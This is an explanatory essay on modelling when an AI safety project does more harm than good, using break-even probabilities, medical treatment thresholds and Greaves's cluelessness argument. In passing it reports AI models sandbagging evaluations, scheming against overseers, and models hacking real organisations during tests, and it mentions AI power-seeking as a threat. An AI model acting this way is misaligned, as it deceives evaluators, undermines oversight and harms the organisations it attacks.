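# Symmetric and asymmetric models of the harm an AI safety project can do

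## How a project meant to make AI safer can do harm

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over them. It covers methods for training AI models to behave as their developers intend, techniques for looking inside the models, tests, security and regulation. Any such project can reduce the danger, have no effect on it, or increase it. Much of the literature on projects that increase the danger is informal. A funder or researcher with doubts about a project has to weigh the chance and likely size of the harm against the benefit. Symmetric models of this decision treat harm as the mirror image of benefit, while asymmetric models allow harm to be larger, smaller or more prone to extremes.

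### One test and three ways it can end

Suppose a small research group builds a new test for dangerous behaviour. The test is a simulated office in which an AI model has a job, some software tools, and an easy way to exceed its instructions, such as a file containing somebody else's password. The group runs the model through the office a few thousand times and counts how often it uses the password. Developers already test their models a lot. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, from November 2026, describes the usual methods, in which evaluators put harmful requests to a model to see whether it refuses, and "red teams" try to get round its safeguards with role-play and repeated questioning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments rely in part on such evaluations when they make highly consequential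 decisions about releasing models.

Suppose the test helps because it shows the model using the password in 4 percent of runs, and the company holds the model back and retrains it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that something similar happened in September 2026, when OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' safety concerns. Nobody can say whether that halt made a catastrophe less likely, but it is the kind of decision a helpful test would lead to.

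The test may also change nothing. The company's own staff may have already found the behaviour, or they may read the result and still release the model on the planned day with the planned safeguards. This null outcome is probably the most common one. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview from July 2025, the host Rob Wiblin thought it overwhelmingly likely that almost all such work would not matter in the end.

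The test can also backfire if the model passes and the company takes the pass as proof of safety, then releases the model months earlier than it would have without the test. Current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Models can also "sandbag", or underperform on purpose during an evaluation. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with general capability, so a model that is only more capable can look safer. The test could backfire even if it misleads nobody. To find a dangerous capability, the group has to elicit it from the model, and the *Singapore Consensus* warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

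### Worse than what?

A project backfires if it leaves the world worse than it would have been without the project, regardless of how things were before it started or what its builders hoped for.

On this definition, a project can fail without backfiring. If the test misses a dangerous behaviour and nobody at the company pays attention to the result, the test has failed but changed nothing. It backfires if the company responds to the same result by dropping a monitoring system it had planned to install, even though the test is equally accurate in both cases.

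A project can also do harm by achieving what its builders wanted. Anthony DiGiovanni's collection of remarks on the subject, *Quotes*, includes an argument by the writer Wei Dai about "legible" safety problems, the ones that company leaders and policymakers can understand. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while a legible problem remains unsolved, so solving one brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on obscure problems that leaders would overlook. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value on average. This conclusion also assumes that the obscure problems are serious and that somebody would use the extra time to solve them. Both assumptions are open to doubt, but the mechanism is possible.

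The comparison includes whatever the project displaces. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* points out that someone who starts a project may accidentally prevent another person from setting up a better version of it. Holden Karnofsky, who works at the AI company Anthropic and earlier cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave an example in the 2025 interview. Researchers find a way to detect "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against the people overseeing it. People get excited about the method and adopt it instead of another approach that would have worked, and the method fails.

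A catastrophe that follows a project does not prove that the project backfired. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, a 2023 software tool that simulates the effects of charitable projects, gives a project no credit in runs where a catastrophe happens despite it. The model counts a project as backfiring only in runs where it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have occurred. Outside a simulation, nobody can observe what would have happened without the project, so even a verdict reached years later is an estimate.

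Backfire includes harm that somebody warned about as well as harm that nobody foresaw. The EA Forum's *Accidental harm* reserves the term in its title for the unforeseen effects of attempts to do good.

### Percentage points of catastrophe probability

Benefit and harm need a common unit, and the natural one here is a percentage point of the probability of catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent without the test and 9.9 percent with it, the test has a benefit of 0.1 point. If the chance with the test is 10.2 percent, the test has done 0.2 point of harm, even if no catastrophe happens.

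Researchers already estimate the probability of catastrophe from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports a mean estimate of 21.5 percent for the chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, and 16.6 percent for the chance that competition among developers does. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses 75 percent for an 18-month burst of very fast progress, a figure from a worked example by forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Gan counts only an irreversible loss of human control, while the experts' "dangerous capabilities" category also includes mass harm by malicious people using AI. Anyone who compares a project's benefit with its harm has to use the same definition of catastrophe and the same period for both.

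The value of a point-saving project also depends on how dangerous the world already is. Gan treats danger as a hazard, a monthly chance of catastrophe that adds up over time, so that a total hazard of $H$ gives a probability of $1 - e^{-H}$. Research that halves the total hazard lowers a probability of 75 percent to 50 percent, a reduction of 25 points. If the hazard is 0.01 a month over one year, the same research lowers the probability from about 11.3 percent to 5.8 percent, a reduction of 5.5 points. These calculations assume that somebody knows how much hazard a piece of research removes, which, as Gan points out, nobody has measured. The 0.1 point in the example above is invented, and the figures that evaluators use for real projects are judgments.

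Measuring harm in points of catastrophe probability leaves out, among other things, any damage short of catastrophe. In July 2026 Anthropic announced, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. In September Google reported that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test of its cybersecurity capabilities. The owners of the hacked systems might reasonably count these break-ins as harm, but they may not raise the probability of catastrophe at all. They may even count as a small benefit, since KTVU reports that calls for a more cautious approach have won wider support after the incidents of recent months.

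Measuring in points also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. A project that makes a takeover by AI one point less likely and a takeover by some human group one point more likely scores zero, although Karnofsky suspects that human rulers might be more likely than AI to inflict suffering on purpose. The measure also leaves out the welfare of AI systems, if they have any, and the cures and income that slower development would delay.

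### Two meanings of "error"

People who worry that a project might be a mistake can mean that its effect will differ from what its builders intended, or that the evaluator (the person deciding whether to fund or join it) has estimated the effect wrongly. The two worries are easy to confuse.

Suppose a funder believes that the test has a 70 percent chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 point and a 30 percent chance of raising it by 0.1 point. If the test raises the risk, the funder's estimate may still have been accurate, because about three in ten such projects should raise it. Now suppose the true chances were 40 and 60 percent. The funder expected the test to lower the risk by 0.04 point on average, but such a test raises it by 0.02 point on average. The estimate was wrong even if this test happens to lower the risk. Spreading money over many independent projects evens out bad luck, but it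 doesn't help a funder who is too optimistic about all of them.

Rethink Priorities separates chance from ignorance in its simulations. One set of random draws determines whether critical events have good, bad or neutral outcomes, and another represents uncertainty about inputs such as how far a project could reduce the yearly risk. Rethink Priorities concedes that the model doesn't cover considerations it may have missed. If it has missed some that would lower the value of certain outcomes, the results will be too optimistic, and running more simulations won't reveal the error.

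Karnofsky said that people will always be prone to overestimate how robustly good their actions are. DiGiovanni is more sceptical, and doubts that anyone can weigh a project's upsides and downsides precisely enough to judge, without being arbitrary, whether it is positive or negative on average.

### Probability of harm, harm ratio, expected value, fat tail

The probability of harm, $q$, is the chance that the project does harm, given that it has any effect. If ten tests out of a thousand change anything, and three of those ten make things worse, $q$ is 30 percent.

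The condition in that definition is easy to overlook. Wiblin first asked Karnofsky whether a project could be 60 percent likely to be positive and 40 percent likely to be "neutral or harmful". That split allows for almost no chance of harm, since nearly all of the 40 percent could be neutral. A little later he set aside work that does not matter and used 60/40 for helping against hurting, which makes $q$ 40 percent. He was also thinking of how the work would look in 20 to 50 years. Karnofsky, who had the whole long-run future in mind, thought even 51/49 was too favourable and put the chance of doing good barely above one half.

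The harm ratio, $r$, is the average harm if the project backfires divided by the average benefit if it helps. A test that adds 0.2 points of risk when it backfires and removes 0.1 points when it helps has a harm ratio of 2.

Expected value is the average of all possible results, each weighted by its probability. A 70 percent chance of a 0.1-point benefit and a 30 percent chance of a 0.2-point harm give an expected benefit of 0.01 point.

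A distribution has a fat tail, also called a heavy tail, when extreme values are common enough to account for much or all of the average. If 99 of every 100 backfires each do 0.01 point of harm and the other does 10 points, that one backfire accounts for about nine-tenths of the average harm. *Counterproductive altruism: The other heavy tail*, a 2020 paper by Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea, takes its subtitle from the idea that harms can have a heavy tail, as benefits can.

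A reader's comment under the forum post *Assessment of AI safety agendas* lists the placeholder values that Rethink Priorities' tool uses for a very large project against AI misalignment. The project has a 97.3 percent chance of having no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70 percent chance that the effect is good and a 30 percent chance that it is bad, and the harm is 30 percent as large as the benefit. So $q$ and $r$ are both 0.3. If the benefit is one point, the average effect, given that there is one, is 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.61 point. Since there is an effect only 2.7 percent of the time, the expected value is about 0.016 point. The high chance of no effect makes the expected value much smaller but cannot make it negative, unless one also counts the money and staff the project uses. Users can change all of these values, and probably should.

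### Three channels, and one insider's list

Capabilities spillover is the use of safety research to make AI systems more powerful or to build them sooner. Race acceleration happens when a project adds to the competition among developers, so that they all hurry. False reassurance is a belief that risk has fallen further than it has, which may lead people to take chances they would otherwise have avoided.

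People in the field raise these worries themselves. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026), a forum post from June of that year, lists eight that Schmied takes seriously. One entry covers spillover from technical work and from recruitment, funding and publicity. Schmied notes there that people now have this concern about interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models) and evaluations, and writes that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This is relevant to racing, which has no entry of its own. Another entry covers misleading or insufficiently useful work that creates a false sense of security. Geoffrey Miller replied to the post that he thought the most significant danger on the list was companies using safety work for show.

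The other entries include bad regulation, political polarisation and an adversarial relationship with AI systems, and some of them cannot be expressed in points of catastrophe probability. Readers proposed more, including violence by people who decide that only extreme action can prevent disaster.

A list like this shows that the worries exist, but not how often the harms occur. Schmied puts the probability that AI safety has been net positive so far at "maybe 60%", and adds that this figure could easily move. This estimate is for the whole field to date, whereas $q$ is for a single project, but it leaves a lot of room for harm.

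One response is to eliminate any option that might have a very big downside, which is the short version of the advice in 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*. If Karnofsky is right that almost any action in AI could have unintended bad effects, this rule could eliminate nearly everything. Someone who wants to work on the problem will have to accept some probability of harm, and needs to know how high that probability can be, for a given harm ratio, before they should drop the project.

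## The break-even probability of harm

An evaluator who has a figure for the harm ratio can use a few lines of algebra to work out how likely harm can be before a project stops being worth doing.

### Deriving the threshold

Write $B$ for the average benefit if the project helps. The average harm if it backfires is then $rB$. Leave the null outcome aside for now and suppose that the project has some effect. It helps with probability $1-q$ and backfires with probability $q$, so its expected value is

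$$(1-q)B - q\,rB = B\,[1 - q(1+r)]$$

This is zero when $q(1+r) = 1$, which gives the break-even probability:

$$q^* = \frac{1}{1+r}$$

The project does more good than harm on average if $q$ is lower than $q^*$, and more harm than good if $q$ is higher. Since $q^*$ depends only on the harm ratio and not on the size of the benefit, a small test that could remove 0.1 point of risk and a treaty that could remove 5 points have the same break-even probability if they have the same harm ratio.

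The denominator is $1+r$ rather than $r$ because each bit of probability that moves from helping to backfiring both removes a chance of the benefit $B$ and adds an equal chance of the harm $rB$.

| Harm ratio ($r$) | Break-even probability ($q^*$) | Share of the benefit left if $q$ is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 77% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 85% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 33% | 70% |
| 5 | 17% | 40% |
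| 10 | 9% | −10% |
| 100 | 1% | −910% |

The last column is the expected value divided by $B$, which is $1 - q(1+r)$, or equivalently $1 - q/q^*$. A project whose probability of harm is half the break-even value therefore has half the value it would have if it could never backfire. With a harm ratio of 2 and a 30 percent chance of harm, the password test has positive expected value, since its break-even probability is 33 percent. But it has only a tenth of the value it would have without the risk of harm, so a funder with better uses for the money should still turn it down.

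The condition is often easier to use as odds. A project is worth doing if

$$\frac{1-q}{q} > r$$

or, in words, if benefit is more than $r$ times as likely as harm. Read the other way, the odds give the largest harm ratio that a project can bear. Rob Wiblin's split of 60/40 between helping and hurting allows harm to be up to 1.5 times as large as benefit. Holden Karnofsky thought even 51/49 too favourable, and 51/49 allows a ratio of only 1.04. Since Karnofsky still put the chance of doing good barely above one half, the two men were less than ten percentage points apart. That doesn't sound like much, but on Karnofsky's view almost any tendency for harms to be larger than benefits makes the average project a bad one.

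For large harm ratios, $q^*$ is close to $1/r$, and the formula becomes hard to use. At a ratio of 100, the evaluator has to tell a project with a 0.5 percent chance of harm from one with a 2 percent chance. Probably no one could do that for a new kind of project, even if they were sure of the ratio, which they usually aren't.

### When the project will probably change nothing

Now bring back the null outcome and give it probability $n$. The project has an effect only with probability $1-n$, so the expected value becomes

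$$(1-n)\,B\,[1 - q(1+r)]$$

The new factor cannot change the sign, so if the project is free, the break-even probability is the same whether $n$ is 10 percent or 99.9 percent.

Projects are not free, though, and people pay the cost whether or not anything comes of the work. Call the cost $c$ and measure it in the same unit as the benefit, as the reduction in risk that the same money and staff would have achieved elsewhere. Rethink Priorities does much the same for research projects in its model, where the cost of research is the good that the money would have done if spent directly on interventions. Subtracting $c$ from the expected value and solving for $q$ again gives

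$$q^* = \frac{1 - \dfrac{c}{(1-n)B}}{1+r}$$

The quantity $(1-n)B$ is what the project would achieve on average if it could never backfire. The fraction in the numerator is the cost as a share of that amount.

The placeholder used earlier for a very large alignment project was a 97.3 percent chance of no effect, so a harmless version of the project would achieve $0.027B$ on average. A cost of one hundredth of the benefit, $0.01B$, uses up 37 percent of that and leaves 63 percent. If harm and benefit are equally large, the break-even probability is half of what is left, about 31 percent, compared with 50 percent without the cost. With a harm ratio of 0.3, the same cost lowers the break-even probability from 77 percent to 48 percent.

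Once there is a cost, the estimate of $n$ matters a lot. Suppose the probability of harm is 30 percent and the harm ratio is 1. At $n = 97.3$ percent the project just passes. At 98 percent the threshold is 25 percent and the project fails. At 99 percent the cost equals the expected benefit of a harmless project, so the threshold is zero and the work isn't worth doing even if it cannot backfire. An evaluator can easily spend weeks on whether a project might do harm when the decision depends on whether it will have any effect.

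The break-even probability also depends on what an evaluator counts as "no effect". Hardly any project changes nothing at all, so an evaluator could reasonably count tiny effects. For example, out of a thousand tests, seven might each remove 0.1 point of risk and three might each add 0.2 point. Then $q$ is 30 percent, $r$ is 2 and the threshold is 33 percent. If another 90 tests have effects of 0.0001 point, half of them good and half bad, an evaluator who includes them finds that $q$ is 48 percent, $r$ is about 0.93 and the threshold is 52 percent. The tests pass either way, because the total good and the total harm barely change. But someone who combined the 48 percent from one evaluator with the ratio of 2 from the other would wrongly conclude that the same tests fail badly, since 48 percent is far above the 33 percent threshold for that ratio.

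### Average harm and typical harm

The harm in the formula is an average over all the ways the project could backfire, weighted by probability. The harm from a typical backfire can be far from this average. In the earlier example of a fat tail, the typical backfire does 0.01 point of harm, but one in a hundred does 10 points, which raises the average to about 0.11 point. If the benefit is always 0.1 point, an evaluator who uses the typical harm gets a harm-to-benefit ratio of 0.1 and a break-even probability of 91 percent. With the average harm, the ratio is 1.1 and the break-even probability is 48 percent. A project with a 60 percent chance of harm therefore looks clearly worthwhile when judged by the typical harm, but it adds about 0.026 point of risk on average.

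The opposite mistake is also possible. If most successes are small and a rare one is very large, the typical benefit is lower than the average, and an evaluator who uses the typical figure will reject good projects.

Health economists face this problem with hospital costs, because most patients cost fairly little and a few cost a great deal. According to the *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs*, policy makers still want the mean. *Health economic analysis of costs of laparoscopic and open surgery*, which compares two ways of operating on rectal cancer, explains that the mean is higher than the cost of a typical patient but can be used to calculate the cost of treating everybody.

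A single safety project has no total bill of this kind, so the case for using averages rests on expected value itself. Someone who rejects expected value as a guide to one-off gambles therefore has no reason to accept the threshold. An average is also very hard to estimate when most of it comes from rare, extreme harms.

When the evaluator is unsure about both $q$ and $r$, averaging each one separately and putting the two averages into the formula works only if $q$ and $r$ are unrelated.

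Suppose the future is equally likely to be calm or a race. In the calm future, the project has a 10 percent chance of backfiring, and the harm would be half the benefit. In the race, the chance is 50 percent, and the harm would be 3.5 times the benefit. The average $q$ is 30 percent and the average $r$ is 2, which puts the project just below the 33 percent threshold, with an expected value of $+0.1B$. But calculating each future separately gives $+0.85B$ for the calm one and $-1.25B$ for the race, which average to $-0.2B$, so the project is harmful in expectation.

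The error is giving the two futures equal weight when averaging the harm. The harm ratio has to be an average over backfires, not over possible futures, and five-sixths of all backfires happen in the race. The average harm given a backfire is therefore $3B$. With $r = 3$, the threshold is 25 percent, and the project correctly fails the test. If the larger harms belonged to the future in which backfires are rarer, equal weighting would make the project look worse than it is.

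Rethink Priorities draws each input to its model independently, and warns that a hidden link between inputs might reverse the results. For example, how likely a project is to backfire might be linked to how fast humanity could settle space. Extinction would prevent far more future lives if settlement were fast, so if backfires were concentrated in those futures, the expected value of the work "might turn out to be massively negative". Rethink Priorities doesn't claim to have found such a link, and treats independence as perhaps the best available assumption until somebody proposes one.

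### The treatment threshold in medicine

Doctors had this formula long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer published a method in the *New England Journal of Medicine* for deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. The doctor should treat only if the probability of disease is above a "therapeutic threshold".

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. A patient with the disease is better off with the treatment than without it, by an amount $B$. A patient without the disease is worse off with it, by an amount $H$. Treating and not treating have equal expected value when the probability of disease is

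$$P_t = \frac{1}{1 + B/H}$$

This is the break-even formula written in terms of the probability of benefit rather than the probability of harm. The probability of disease is the probability that treatment helps, so it corresponds to $1-q$, and $H/B$ is the harm ratio $r$. Treating when the chance of disease is above $P_t$ is the same as treating when the chance of harm is below $1/(1+r)$.

The thresholds can be low. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) calculates that if the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, treatment is right whenever the chance of disease exceeds 10 percent. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives example losses of 95 units for an untreated disease, 15 for a treated one, and 5 for unneeded treatment of a healthy person. The benefit is then 80 and the harm is 5, so the doctor should treat whenever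 the chance of disease is above about 6 percent, even if she is 90 percent sure that the patient is healthy.

*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes doctors doing something like this by intuition. They may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it kills and they have to act quickly. But they want to be nearly certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before giving chemotherapy.

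Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extends the method to cases in which the doctor can order another test first. It has two thresholds, one between doing nothing and testing, and one between testing and treating straight away. Both depend on how reliable and how risky the test is.

Opinions differ on how much the idea has changed medicine. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* describes the threshold as a pivotal concept of evidence-based medicine, while Djulbegovic and colleagues write that clinicians have not used the model widely because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. The 2014 survey gave 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, invented cases of lung clots and leukaemia. More of them chose treatment as the ratio of benefit to harm rose, as the formula implies. But a model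 that combined the calculation with anticipated regret predicted their answers better than the calculation alone, even though the researchers had told them the calculated threshold at the start of each set of cases. The sample was small, and the survey concerns what doctors do rather than what they should do, but a funder may also find a calculated threshold hard to follow.

### A project with no trial data

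The algebra doesn't refer to patients or repeated trials, so it also applies to a one-off project. It also works with rough inputs. In *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a 1999 commentary on the original paper, Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi note that a doctor without exact values can vary the inputs and see whether the conclusion holds. Similarly, if the harm ratio is 2, a funder doesn't need to know whether the probability of harm is 10 or 25 percent, because both are below the break-even probability of 33 percent.

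The formula can include value judgments as well as facts. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a multiplier for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment relative to the harms of the disease. A funder who considers causing a given harm twice as bad as failing to prevent it can likewise double $r$, which lowers the break-even probability of a symmetric project from 50 to 33 percent.

A safety project lacks the kind of data doctors use to estimate these numbers. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that a doctor cannot know what a drug will do to one patient, so the decision has to rest on results from groups of patients in trials. *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making* describes how doctors could estimate the inputs from population norms and set the threshold for each disease before seeing any patients. There is no comparable record of many simulated-office tests, released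 under similar conditions, that shows which ones led a company to ship a dangerous model. The evaluator has to estimate $q$ and $r$ by judgment, and the formula cannot correct a bad estimate.

The doctor's uncertainty is also easier to resolve. The patient either has the disease or doesn't when the doctor decides, and a better test might settle the question. Whether a company will read too much into a passing score depends on choices its managers haven't made yet, so no test could settle it in advance, though asking the company beforehand what it would do with each result could provide some evidence.

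Evaluators, like doctors who use the model, have to keep the probability and the harm separate. Djulbegovic and colleagues explain that if doctors define a disease by the event that the treatment should prevent, such as another blood clot, the clots enter the calculation twice, once in the probability and once in the benefit. For an AI example, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a false pass leads to an early release, and the early release adds 0.2 percentage point to the probability of catastrophe. The expected harm is 0.06 point. Another evaluator might define the backfire as an actual catastrophe that the release causes, with a probability of 0.06 percent and a harm of 100 points, which also gives 0.06 point. But an evaluator who multiplies the 0.06 percent by the 0.2 point counts the low probability of catastrophe twice and gets an expected harm 500 times too small.

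*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* explains that the medical model also assumes a choice between two actions and two states of the patient. People who design a safety project have more options. The group with the simulated office could send its results to the company and leave the method unpublished, or refuse to describe any result as a "pass". Each version has its own $q$, $r$ and cost. If the first version fails the threshold, it may be sensible to change the project and calculate again. A small pilot would correspond to the further test in the 1980 paper, although a pilot can also reassure people falsely.

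Gouvernet and colleagues think it natural that people accept this kind of calculation more readily for populations than for individuals. A funder with two hundred grants is roughly in the position of a health official, as long as the grants don't all go wrong for the same reason. A researcher choosing one project for the next three years is closer to the position of a patient.

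## Models in which harm mirrors benefit

The simplest assumption is that the harm ratio equals 1. Under this assumption, if a bad score on the password test would delay a release by a month, a falsely reassuring pass would bring it forward by a month, and the two would matter equally. People who call harm and benefit symmetric may mean this, or they may mean that a project's effect is as likely to be above its average as below it. A higher chance of harm always makes a project worse under the first assumption, but may make no difference under the second.

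### The sign-flip model and the even-noise model

In the sign-flip model, a project that has any effect either lowers the probability of catastrophe by $B$ or raises it by the same $B$. Its expected value is

$$(1-q)B - qB = (1-2q)B$$

Every percentage point added to the probability of harm takes away 2 percent of $B$, and at 50 percent nothing is left.

In the even-noise model, the effect of the project is

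$$X = \mu + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the average effect, here a benefit, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that is as likely to push the result up by any given amount as to push it down. The noise averages zero, so the expected value is $\mu$ however large the noise is. The chance of harm does depend on the noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

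$$q = \Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

If a project has an average benefit of 0.1 point and a standard deviation of 1 point, it does harm whenever the result falls more than a tenth of a standard deviation below the average, which happens 46 percent of the time. Its expected value is still 0.1 point, the same as for a project that removes 0.1 point of risk with certainty.

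| Standard deviation (points) | Chance of harm | Expected value, even noise | Expected value, sign-flip with $B$ = 0.1 and the same chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0.1 | 0.068 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 0.1 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 46% | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 49.6% | 0.1 | 0.0008 |

The even-noise project keeps its value because the good results grow along with the bad ones. With a standard deviation of 1, the average good result is about 0.84 point and the average bad result about 0.76. The harm ratio is therefore 0.91 and the break-even probability is 52 percent, so a project with a 46 percent chance of harm passes. The threshold formula works for both models. But anyone who assumes that "symmetric" means a harm ratio of exactly 1 will get the wrong answer for the even-noise model, because it is symmetric around 0.1 rather than zero.

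This matters when someone raises a new worry. Suppose a colleague points out that the company's managers might misread the results of the password test. If they are as likely to become too careful as too relaxed, and extra care lowers the risk as much as relaxation raises it, misreadings make the outcome noisier but the test is worth as much as before. If managers nearly always misread results in the relaxed direction, the test is worth less. Reporting only that the chance of harm has risen from 40 to 46 percent doesn't distinguish these cases. That rise cuts the project's value by 60 percent in the sign-flip model but may not reduce it at all in the even-noise model.

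### Why anyone would expect symmetry

One argument for symmetry is that small changes tend to have proportional effects. Let $R(t)$ be the risk when a company releases its model at time $t$. If a project moves the release by a small amount $\delta$, the risk changes by about $R'(t)\,\delta$, so an equal move in the other direction has about the opposite effect. The same is true of small changes in the hazard. With the earlier hazard of 0.01 a month over one year, cutting the hazard by 1 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1065 percentage points, and raising it by 1 percent adds 0.1064 percentage points. The approximation fails for large changes in risk, but few single projects cause them.

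This is a decent argument for a harm ratio near 1 if the project pushes equally hard in both directions, but the calculus doesn't guarantee that it does. A failing score might delay the release by a month, while a pass might bring it forward by a week or half a year, and only someone who knows the company could guess which. The argument also has no bearing on $q$.

The other part of the case concerns effects that nobody has thought of. An evaluator can list a handful of things the password test might do, but the test will also have many other effects over the following decades. There may be no reason to expect these to be good or harmful on balance. If so, the evaluator can use the listed effects to estimate the average outcome and treat the rest as symmetric noise around it.

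### Greaves on effects that cancel

The philosopher Hilary Greaves examines this reasoning in *Cluelessness* (2016). Her example is a person who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Stopping changes the timing of both their journeys, which delays or speeds up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' difference is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly a consequence of stopping to help. These consequences are far larger than the benefit to the old lady.

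Greaves points out that the unforeseen effects of an act such as helping an old lady almost certainly don't cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit at random, the total is a random walk, and its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects. After 10,000 effects, the average distance is about 80 units. Most of the effects have cancelled, but the remainder is still far larger than a foreseen benefit of one unit. So nobody can be much more than 50 percent confident that helping her will turn out for the best.

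The effects do cancel in expectation. For any story in which helping her leads to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an exact and equally plausible counterpart in which walking past does. If the two stories are given equal probability, together they add nothing to the expected value of helping. This is the even-noise model with very large noise. The chance of harm is close to one half, but the foreseen benefit still determines whether helping has the higher expected value.

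Giving the two stories equal probability relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that people should assign equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no more evidence for one than for another. Many philosophers reject the principle because the resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, while listing ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but thinks some restricted version must be true, since people who refused all such reasoning would have no grounds for believing their doctors about the results of medical trials. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the restriction. She claims that the principle clearly applies to the dictator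 stories, and that seems right, because they differ only in which action comes at the beginning.

She then describes a different predicament, complex cluelessness, in which there are some reasons to think that the indirect effects of one action would tend to be much better, some reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. Its evaluators count the children it saves, but saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Those arguments aren't symmetric. Greaves writes that no sensible principle requires someone to assign a claim a probability of exactly 50 percent just because the arguments about it are inconclusive.

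Most worries about AI safety projects are of this complex sort. An evaluator can ignore the possibility that a test delays somebody's bus and so changes which politicians are born. But the suspicion that a passing score will encourage an early release rests on one view of how companies behave, and the hope that a failing score will prevent one rests on another. Setting $q$ at 50 percent because good people disagree, or setting the average of the indirect effects at zero, would be arbitrary. Greaves explores using a range of probabilities instead of a single number, which affects how one should decide.

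Greaves isn't sure how much this predicament should trouble anyone. Choosing a degree course or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people manage it without being paralysed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply by another philosopher, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, so even the person helping the old lady has more to worry about than Greaves allows. If that were correct, evaluators could no longer justify ignoring a project's unforeseen effects. The objection is hard to accept in the dictator case because the two stories match exactly, but the effects that people in AI safety argue about rarely match like that.

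### Karnofsky's odds

Holden Karnofsky's reasons for doubt fit Greaves's complex cases well. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he tends to think "it's worse than 51/49". He added that the figure will get closer to "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny amount, as people learn more about the considerations they have missed.

He said that work that stops AI systems from seizing power may help the wrong humans seize it, and that techniques for keeping AI under control might leave unwise people permanently in charge of systems with better values than theirs. A researcher might also do excellent work but annoy one important person at the wrong moment. He agreed that 60/40 becomes more reasonable as the scope of the work shrinks, and suggested that people who want a small but robustly positive impact consider farm animal welfare or global poverty instead. He still called AI safety a great cause to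 work in, and said he has to live with the possibility that his own impact will be negative.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, and his wife is a cofounder and the president of the company. Wiblin put the family's stake at tens of millions of dollars and conceivably hundreds of millions. Karnofsky called the worry about bias completely legitimate and told listeners not to trust people at AI companies. The direction of any bias here is hard to judge. Someone with that much money in an AI company has a reason to exaggerate the good its safety work does, and he did the opposite. But if nearly everything in AI is close to a coin flip, critics who say that working at such a company does harm can't be very sure of it either. His odds are one informed person's impression, and he offered no data for them.

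In the sign-flip model, a project with a 51 percent chance of helping and a 49 percent chance of doing equal harm has an expected value of $0.02B$, a fiftieth of what it would be worth if it could never backfire. The expected value falls to zero when the ratio of harm to benefit reaches about 1.04, and at a ratio of 1.1 it is $-0.029B$. If the chance of helping is $50+\varepsilon$ percent, the expected value is positive only when the ratio is below about $1 + \varepsilon/25$. At 50.1 percent that limit is 1.004, and nobody can estimate the harm from a safety project to within half a percent.

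Costs can just as easily make such a project not worthwhile. If the project has the 97.3 percent chance of no effect used earlier, and 51/49 odds of a benefit rather than an equal harm when it does have an effect, its expected value is $0.027 \times 0.02B$, or about 1/1,850 of the benefit $B$. The project stops being worthwhile once its cost exceeds that amount.

The same odds imply a much higher value in the even-noise model. A project that removes 0.1 point of risk on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, also has a 51 percent chance of helping, and it would still be worthwhile at a modest cost. Someone could therefore consistently believe both that the odds are 51/49 and that the work is highly valuable. Karnofsky seems to have had something closer to the sign-flip model in mind, since he said that uncertainty about the sign partly offsets the size of the impact people hope for,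 which it does not do in the even-noise model.

### Picking the project that looks best

The models so far have put the noise in a project's effects. Evaluators' estimates of those effects are also noisy, and symmetric noise in them causes problems once someone uses the estimates to choose between projects.

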